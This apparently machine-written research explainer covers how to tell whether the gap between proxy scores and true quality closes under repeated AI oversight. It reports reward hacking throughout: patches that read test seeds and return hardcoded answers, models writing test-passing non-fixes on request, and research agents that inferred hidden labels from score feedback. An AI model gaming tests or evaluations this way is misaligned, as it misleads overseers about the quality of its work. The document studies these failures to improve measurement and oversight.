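# Experimental designs for telling a converging oversight gap from a fixed or receding one

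## What the oversight gap is and how it can change

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work and using that judgement to train or correct it. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or an automatic test. Overseers rarely measure exactly what people want. They produce an approximate measure, called the proxy score, which developers train the system to raise. The gold score is the best available measure of what people want, and researchers hide it from the overseers and the training process. The oversight gap is the difference between what the overseers' process achieves and what people want.

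When developers find a gap, they usually add checks such as more rounds of feedback, AI critics, or harder tests. The proxy score then tends to go up, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the gap has shrunk.

### Code and the tests that grade it

The most familiar case is programming. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model gets a bug report from an open-source project and writes a fix, called a patch, and the project's tests run automatically on the result. The test suite is the overseer, and the share of tasks whose patch passes is the proxy score.

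The goal, though, is code that a project's maintainers would accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used maintainers' decisions as the gold measure in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others were just untidy.

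Reward hacking is narrower than that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for optimisation that moves a model towards high-scoring outputs while the quality people wanted gets worse. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports blunt examples in the data behind an open coding agent. One patch detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. Rajan ran 873 solutions that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix, and an AI reviewer judged 60 of them to be wrong. A wrong solution that passes does not prove hacking, since honest mistakes can also pass tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how hacking emerges, counts a solution as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns hardcoded answers.

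Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so correct code fails, while others check too little and pass incomplete fixes. These errors can cancel in an average. If, out of a hundred patches, a test suite passes ten wrong ones and fails ten correct ones, the proxy score equals the gold score even though the suite misjudges a fifth of the patches.

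### Why the visible score cannot settle the question

The usual explanation for the gap is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. It began as a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, and Marilyn Strathern later popularised it, as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) recount in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. A score can track quality well until somebody tries to raise it, because they will then find whatever raises the score, including things that have nothing to do with quality.

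A proxy score can rise faster than quality without any cheating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Choosing the outputs with the highest proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores 20 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 10 points better than average, so quality still rises, but half as fast as the score.

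Now suppose a developer runs four rounds of oversight and watches the proxy score climb from 70 to 92. Three quite different histories of the gold score fit:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score in every case | 70 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Closing case: gold score | 60 | 74 | 85 | 91 |
| Closing case: proxy minus gold | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Steady case: gold score | 60 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
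| Steady case: proxy minus gold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Widening case: gold score | 60 | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| Widening case: proxy minus gold | 10 | 15 | 22 | 28 |

The developer sees only the top row. In the widening case, the last round made the system worse while its proxy score rose by four points. Because the proxy scores are identical in every case, no statistical analysis of them can tell the cases apart without gold labels.

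Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a similar case in a production system. A prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new wording used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

### Three formulas for the gap

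The table uses the simplest formula:

Gap = proxy score − gold score

The oversight gap measures how far the visible score, or proxy, overstates true quality. The proxy and true scores must share a scale, and Wahi warns that changing the proxy's units or zero point changes the gap, so a study should report both scores alongside the difference. It should also state which score is subtracted from which, since Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" as the reverse, true reward minus proxy.

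A researcher can also leave the proxy out of it:

Shortfall = best attainable gold score − current gold score

Or express the shortfall as a share of where it started:

Share still open = current shortfall ÷ initial shortfall = 1 − PGR

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, with a weak model standing in for the people. They trained the weak model on true labels and recorded its performance. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included, and recorded that too. Finally they trained the strong model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Then:

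PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on true labels. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. For a series of oversight rounds, the starting gold score replaces the weak supervisor's performance in the calculation.

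The formulas can disagree. Here is the steady case again, with 100 as the best attainable score:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy minus gold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortfall from 100 | 40 | 30 | 22 | 18 |
| Share still open (1 − PGR) | 100% | 75% | 55% | 45% |

Over the four rounds, proxy minus gold stayed at 10, while the shortfall fell by more than half. A developer needs the top row to decide how far to trust the score, and the other rows to judge how good the system is. The constant difference may be harmless for training because, as Wahi points out, a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount still ranks outputs correctly. But averages can't show whether the error is the same for every output. A developer could also bring proxy minus gold down to zero by making the tests stricter, without improving the system.

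A weakness of the shortfall is that it depends on the choice of ceiling. If the best anyone could do in the steady case were 85, the final shortfall would be 3 instead of 18. Similarly, METR's 24.2-point gap grows to 34.9 points without the adjustment for maintainers who reject a third of good human patches.

PGR is unreliable when the strong model's ceiling is close to the weak model's score. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak model scored 0.894 on a commonsense test where the strong model's ceiling was 0.891, so there was no gap to recover and PGR was meaningless. On a general knowledge test, the weak model scored 0.579 and the ceiling was 0.609. That gap is only three points, so a one-point change in accuracy moves PGR by a third.

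### Converging, fixed and receding gaps

Let k be the amount of oversight effort, measured in rounds, patches, layers of checking or hours. A gap is converging if it tends to zero as k grows, and fixed if it levels off at a floor above zero. It is receding if it widens, or if it reopens whenever the system gets stronger or somebody fixes a known error. These are claims about the long run, so four rounds can't prove any of them. The gap in the closing case might stay at 1 forever. The label also depends on the formula, since the gap in the steady case is fixed when measured as proxy minus gold but still shrinking when measured as shortfall.

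The argument for convergence is that feedback corrects the proxy where it has gone wrong. Many developers train language models against a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. As training changes the language model, its outputs drift away from those the reward model learned from, and the predictions get worse. Labelling the new outputs and retraining the reward model on them corrects this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process and found that the problem generally eased from round to round. But the gains tailed off after about three rounds and a small gap remained, so the results are also consistent with a gap that never fully closes.

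A floor is plausible because overseers share blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two overseers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both overseers. At a correlation of 0.3, close to what the study measured, it is about 2.5%. At worst it is 5%, and then the less accurate overseer catches nothing that the better one missed.

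One remedy is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tried this with 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, errors were less correlated in mixed pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Pairing may also become less useful over time, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

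There is also a theoretical case for a floor. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that if an evaluation covers only some of the qualities people care about, a system with limited effort that responds to the evaluation will generally neglect the others. The proof assumes that some quality always goes unchecked, which may not hold if a developer keeps adding checks. The theorem therefore explains why a floor could exist but doesn't show that any particular system has one.

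Wang and Huang extend the argument to a growing gap. Tools can interact in pairs, so the number of things worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, there are at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and 210 with 20. Three checks per tool would cover at most 55% of them with 10 tools and 29% with 20. The result would not apply to a developer whose checking budget also grew with the square of the number of tools, but few budgets grow that fast.

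The more direct reason to expect a receding gap is that optimisation finds new flaws. Rajan asked AI models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. On 22.4% of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, against the same tests. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on cases described in the bug report are counted. These models were trying to cheat on request, so the figures measure what flaws are available to find, and an ordinary model in training may find fewer of them.

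Models can keep finding flaws even as known ones are patched. In the simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), scores levelled off early in 100 rounds of training, but the number of discovered loopholes kept rising even though each round could add new rules against them. Many of the patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but did not fix the mechanism behind it.

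METR's comparison, the everyday case, points weakly the same way. The models' scores from maintainers improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap is well established in this comparison, but its direction is uncertain.

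### What every design must specify

An experiment on the oversight gap has to state what its gold score actually measures. Maintainers' judgments are a useful but noisy standard, since maintainers turn down a third of the human patches that their own projects merged. Wahi advises describing the independent measure accurately and not treating it as an oracle.

The description of an experiment also has to specify which oversight effort varies. Training for ten rounds against an unchanged test suite is a different experiment from training for ten rounds while someone repairs the suite after each one, though both could be reported as k = 10.

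Optimisation pressure needs to be stated separately because it can change the gap while the overseer stays the same, as it did with Rajan's attackers. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis, as pressure on an unchanged proxy keeps growing, the gold score can rise to its maximum, stay below it or fall to its minimum, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Rare, very large errors are the dangerous ones, because under enough pressure they account for most of the top-scoring outputs. Pressure is often measured by KL distance, which tracks how far training has moved a model's outputs from where they started. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further by this measure than picking the best of many samples does. They advise against using KL distance to compare methods, even though it gave them clean fitted laws within each method.

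Finally, the result depends on which population of errors the experiment samples. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. On chat tasks they reached a PGR of 0.97, which leaves 3% of the gap open. The same method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Sampling only chat tasks would have made the gap look nearly closed. Errors can also move out of the sampled population during oversight, and detecting this takes separate tests.

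## Simulated ground truth: gold reward models over repeated training rounds

People's judgements are the obvious gold labels for a chat model, but following a gap through many rounds of training takes far too many of them. METR's comparison used 296 AI patches, whereas a curve that tracks quality during training can need thousands of judgements at every point. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a large reward model instead of people. The model's score for an answer counts as that answer's true quality, so a researcher can get the gold score of any answer at any time.

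### How the simulation works

The experiment has five steps:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, becomes the gold model.
2. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring answer counts as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them kept back for validation.
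3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn to predict these preferences. They are the proxies.
4. The researchers optimise a language model, called the policy, against one proxy.
5. The gold model scores the policy's new answers, and the researchers record the result next to the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues used two methods for the fourth step. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is the output. In reinforcement learning, the PPO algorithm changes the policy itself in small updates that raise the proxy score.

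The gold model's preferences influence training through the proxy. Only its scores on the final answers are hidden from training, and even those can leak into it if researchers keep using them to make choices.

### Two formulas for the gold score

In these experiments the gold score climbed along with the proxy score, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is called overoptimisation. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL distance from its starting point. They fitted one formula for each method:

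Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, and log is the natural logarithm. α controls the gain from optimisation, and β controls how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Each method has its own fitted values.

Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different errors in the proxy. Noise in the proxy lowers α, as in the earlier example where quality rose half as fast as the score. β mostly reflects the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping.

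With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in both formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to 0 at d = 4. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 5 when d is about 20.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The extrapolation was smaller than those numbers suggest, because KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. Taking sixty times as many samples raised d, the square root of KL distance, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

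"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a formula for the gold score but found no satisfactory one for the proxy score. It therefore has no formula for proxy minus gold, the gap a developer would most like to predict. Larger proxies had smaller β. A 6-billion-parameter policy opened almost the same proxy–gold gap as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

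### What the formula predicts for k rounds

All of this concerns a single fixed proxy, but Gao and colleagues also worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if developers retrain the proxy between rounds.

Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each. One round covers d/k, so it should earn

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k such rounds gives

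R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of retraining is therefore βd log k. The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Under these assumptions, retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but does not affect the α part of the problem, which is ordinary noise.

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the predictions are:

| Rounds (k) | Distance per round | Predicted gold score |
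|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 11.7 |

The formula breaks down at the bottom of the table. At k = 10, each round covers a distance of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the penalty for overoptimisation disappears. With more rounds, the logarithm turns negative and the penalty becomes a bonus, so the score exceeds αd and grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues knew that their formula fails at very short distances and warned that the k-round result holds only up to some maximum k, but they could not say what that maximum is. Because the formula has no asymptote, we can't use it to determine whether repeated oversight closes the gap.

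### A direct test over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the training rounds instead of extrapolating to them. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model supplied preferences between the answers, a new proxy learned from those preferences, and the policy trained against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. They used eight random seeds for nearly every set-up and four for one.

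A developer who repeats this loop has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds, and the answer turned out to matter a great deal:

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only; average of their scores; lowest of their scores; average of their weights | Little difference with 70M proxies; combining scores helped more with 160M proxies |
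| Policy | Continue from the last one; go part of the way back; restart from the original | Restarting was the most reliable |

With the best combination, keeping all comparisons and restarting the policy, the average gap between proxy and gold narrowed from round to round. The gold score at a given KL distance also improved. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved beyond about 200 nats (the unit of KL distance when logarithms are natural). By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range with all three ways of carrying over comparisons, as long as the policy restarted each time. But a small gap remained after the fourth round with every option, and most showed the same slowdown after the third.

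Keeping the comparisons from every round means that the fourth proxy learns from 4,000 comparisons and the first from only 1,000, so some of the improvement could come from having more data. It can't all come from that, because results also improved when the training set stayed the same size. Still, the first round may have been unusually weak. Gao and colleagues found that their proxies barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although that threshold may differ for other models.

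The runs that continued from the last policy come closest to the k-round formula, in which each round starts where the previous one stopped. After overoptimising in the second round, these policies never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This counts against assuming that α and β stay constant, but it doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because every round added a full 6,000 steps of training instead of splitting a fixed distance into shorter pieces. A policy damaged in one round may have too little variety left in its answers for the next round to improve it.

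### Why the averages moved together while the distributions did not

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, with less reassuring results. In all four rounds, the two distributions first grew more alike, then grew apart again as the policy moved to high KL distances. The effect was strongest in the first round.

Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity function that is high for two scores close together and low for two scores far apart:

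MMD² = average similarity among proxy scores + average similarity among gold scores − 2 × average similarity between proxy and gold scores

If the two distributions match, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to have mean zero and variance one before calculating it. This preserves each model's ranking of the answers but removes any difference between the averages, so the MMD measures only differences in shape.

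Suppose the proxy scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the gold model scores them 4, 4, 4 and 8. Both sets average 5, so the mean gap is zero. The distributions still differ, because the proxy gives widely different scores to three answers that the gold model scores as equally mediocre. Training a policy on the proxy would push it to replace answers scored 2 with answers scored 6, with no gain in gold score. Such errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because optimisation selects those.

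MMD does not measure whether the two models agree about any particular answer. If the gold model gave those four answers 8, 6, 4 and 2, exactly reversing the proxy's ranking, both the mean gap and the difference in distributions would be zero. In the four-round experiment, training on only the latest comparisons produced consistently low MMD in the final round, but keeping all comparisons produced better gold scores. Researchers who want to claim convergence should also report how often the proxy and gold models rank pairs of the policy's current answers the same way.

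### What four rounds can show about a limit

Shrinking gains are weak evidence of a plateau. In the table of predictions above, the second round adds 1.7 points, the third 1.0 and the fourth 0.7, even though the formula has no ceiling. Distinguishing slow growth from a real ceiling takes more rounds and careful curve fitting.

Four rounds are more useful for comparing methods. By the second round, the method that kept all the comparisons was already ahead, and the policies that never restarted had failed.

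Wolf and colleagues point to a theoretical result about the long-run behavior of models that influence their own future data. A reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it produced gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable reward model if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally violates the second condition, because a slight change in rewards can make a very different policy optimal. So the theorem doesn't guarantee fast convergence here, but it doesn't rule out convergence.

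Even if repeated training converges, it may converge to the wrong result. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) attributes this to the policy generating the training data for the next reward model, an influence that ordinary training ignores. The policy learns to produce answers that the current reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce the mistake.

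Gauthier and colleagues' simplest neural-network experiment ran for 4,000 rounds with exact labels. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, true quality had a single sharp peak, and a small network served as the reward model. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. When they added a correction for the policy's influence on future rewards, the policy reached the peak, but this version needed access to true quality. A version of the correction without that access, tested on a small language model, beat standard training in 54.6% of the comparisons that had a winner.

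The drift was more likely when the reward network was too small to represent true quality, and enlarging the network helped considerably. The network also learned from only the 50 most recent samples, so forgetting may have contributed. This is a toy problem, but it shows that thousands of rounds and perfect labels do not guarantee a converging gap.

### How much more labels help

Rounds are one way to count oversight effort, and comparisons are another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, together with the KL distance the policy may travel, K. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

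√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities is the bottleneck. Letting the policy move further doesn't help when there is little data, and it risks overoptimisation, while more data doesn't help if the limit on distance is tight. Under this theory, K should therefore rise in step with log M. For best-of-n, this means using roughly four times as many samples when there are four times as many comparisons.

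They tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any amount of best-of-n sampling. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M for the test to distinguish them. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fit better.

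Either way, the gain grows slowly. If it is exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. But √log M never levels off, so this law, like the k-round formula, has no asymptote. In the theory, gold scores follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so there is no best attainable score. To measure a shortfall, a researcher has to supply a ceiling, for instance by training a policy directly on the gold scores.

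The law may also be too pessimistic for repeated rounds. Aouad and colleagues chose their pairs in advance, whereas repeated training collects comparisons where the policy has just moved and the proxy is likely to be wrong. They leave that case, human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Why ensembles leave a remainder

Another way to add oversight is to train several reward models and train the policy to score well on all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with a gold model and five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

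The most cautious approach uses the lowest of the five scores, so a bad answer earns a high reward only if every proxy overrates it. Another averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, both methods removed visible overoptimisation, even with noisy labels. A plain average did not remove it when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small penalty on KL distance. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

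The results were less encouraging with real human preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, especially when each member came from a separate pretraining run. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, ensembles with separate pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. But some errors survived because every member made them. On one task, lists rose from about 8% of the answers in the preference data to about half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on another task, and on a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped their numbers.

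*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the earlier argument about shared blind spots. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors average out, but any bias they share remains. The policy converges to the one that is best according to the members' average, so their shared bias determines the height of the floor.

### Whether a network can stand in for people

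The contrast between those two ensemble studies is relevant to the main objection to this design, which is that a gold model may be a poor substitute for human intent. A gold model is itself a neural network, and another network can learn to imitate it. With enough data and a large enough proxy, the gap between the two could close almost completely. Human intent may be harder to learn because people are inconsistent, care about things they don't mention, and sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

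The evidence supports the objection. In the toy experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, convergence depended on whether the reward network could represent true quality, which may be easier in a simulation than in real life. Similarity between the proxy and its judge can also hide errors. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their policies twice, once with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and once with a separate language model not trained on that data. Grading with the separate model revealed more reward hacking. The original 2022 design is vulnerable to this problem because its gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues improved on it by using different model families for the gold model and the proxies.

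Random label noise imitates only part of the error in human ratings. It captures disagreement among raters, which a proxy can average away with enough data, but not mistakes that all the raters share, which averaging can't remove.

Gold models are useful because they allow measurements that nobody could afford to make with human raters. Wolf and colleagues scored answers to 2,000 instructions every 300 steps through four rounds, or roughly 160,000 gold scores for one seed of one set-up. Training took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, and the gold scoring took another 18. Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million answers for their evaluation. Without measurements on this scale, researchers could not have fitted the curves, compared the ways of carrying data over, or noticed the distributions diverging at high KL distance.

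The objection also weakens evidence that a gap closes more than evidence that it stays open. A gap that closes against a gold model may still be open against people. But when a gap stays open even against a learnable target with consistent labels, human intent is unlikely to be easier, unless the proxies were simply too small. Proxy size is a concern in the four-round experiment, where the gold model was at least 40 times larger than the proxies.

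Human evaluators can instead check the simulation's general pattern at a few points, which costs less. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes many rounds of retraining chat models in production, with human evaluators comparing new versions with the previous ones. The reward models predicted that new versions would win 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, but their win rates with human evaluators were 50.2% to 52.5%. In the twelfth version, the predicted win rate from one reward model jumped above 70% while real users' engagement fell.

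## Keeping gold labels hidden when they are used many times

A gold model can label new answers at almost no cost, but expert labels are expensive, so most projects set aside one test set and reuse it after every change to the system. Nobody trains on the labels, but people use the scores to decide which changes to keep, and after enough decisions the test score becomes another proxy score.

### How a held-out set wears out

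Selection alone can do this. Suppose a team tries 150 methods, each no better than a coin flip, on a test of 200 yes-or-no questions. Scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of the 150 will score around 59% on average if the methods' errors are independent. On new questions, that method will fall back to about 50%. The effect is smaller with real methods because they tend to miss the same questions.

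Scores also reveal information about the labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this on the kind of leaderboard used by the competition site Kaggle. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that beat chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined submission beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions the leaderboard scores. In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

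An honest analyst can get the same result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, which looks like good practice, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

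### How much feedback to release

If a team fixes its k methods before anyone sees a score, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The error to allow for therefore grows only with √(log k), where k is the number of methods, so going from 100 methods to 10,000 multiplies it by 1.4. When each method can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k, so the same increase multiplies it by 10.

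The difference comes from the number of possible histories. If all the feedback so far fits into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ histories. Each could have led the team to a different next method, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. A score on a 4,000-question test can carry up to 12 bits, while a pass or fail carries at most one.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The program compares a method's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the noise experiment, with settings looser than the proof requires.

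Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, the released score can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, a weakness that matters for teams of AI agents.

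The practical rule is to release decisions instead of scores, count the favourable ones, and replace the set after a fixed number. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) turns this into a test for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and *TAME* (2026) extends it to separate estimates for several categories of task. With one category and one candidate per round, TAME's bound on the error is

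ε = √[(a · ln(T + 1) + ln(2T/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Here T is the number of rounds, a is the number of acceptances before the set is replaced, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a set of 2,000 items and δ = 5%:

| Use of the set | Error to allow for |
|---|---|
| One score for one method | 3.0 points |
| 100 accept-or-reject decisions, at most 5 acceptances | 8.9 points |
| 100 accept-or-reject decisions, at most 20 acceptances | 15.9 points |

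The first row is the ordinary bound for a single fixed method. The other rows' bounds hold only if whoever proposes the candidates learns nothing about the set except the decisions.

These are worst cases, and ordinary research often does much better. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder hardly changed the ranking, because the normal leaderboard had barely overfitted. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers an explanation from tests of Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. If a short description can reproduce an agent's final strategy, the strategy can't contain much information about particular test labels, however long the search was. But the same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data.

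### Nine agents with unlimited scores

The Anthropic study that produced the PGR of 0.97 mentioned earlier had almost none of these protections. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model 4 billion.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over, each with a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They shared findings and code, and reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

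The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could test ideas as often as it liked by sending predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. Some agents worked out labels from changes in the score. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split" (OOD means out-of-distribution, or drawn from different sources).

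Capping the number of submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser caps, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

Anthropic reports that it detected hacks and disqualified those entries, but disqualification doesn't remove ordinary selection. The 0.97 is still the best of many attempts on one set of labels, while the human baseline is the best of four methods. The tests on other data are therefore more informative:

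| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | Examples outside the training data, but with scores visible to the agents | PGR 0.97 |
| Mathematics | The task and the data | PGR 0.94 |
| Coding | The task and the data | PGR 0.47 |
| Production training of Claude Sonnet 4 | The models, the data and the training system | +0.5 points, within noise |

The mathematics and coding tests show whether the idea works beyond the task that produced it. Wen and colleagues let the settings change but not the method. Even the coding score of 0.47 was double the human baseline. The agents' second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which are much less accurate on code.

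So a drop between tasks may occur because the method needs an ability that the model lacks elsewhere, rather than because it overfitted the chat labels. Testing on a fresh set of chat comparisons, which the table doesn't include, would separate the two explanations. Only the labels would change, so any fall from 0.97 would measure the overfitting directly.

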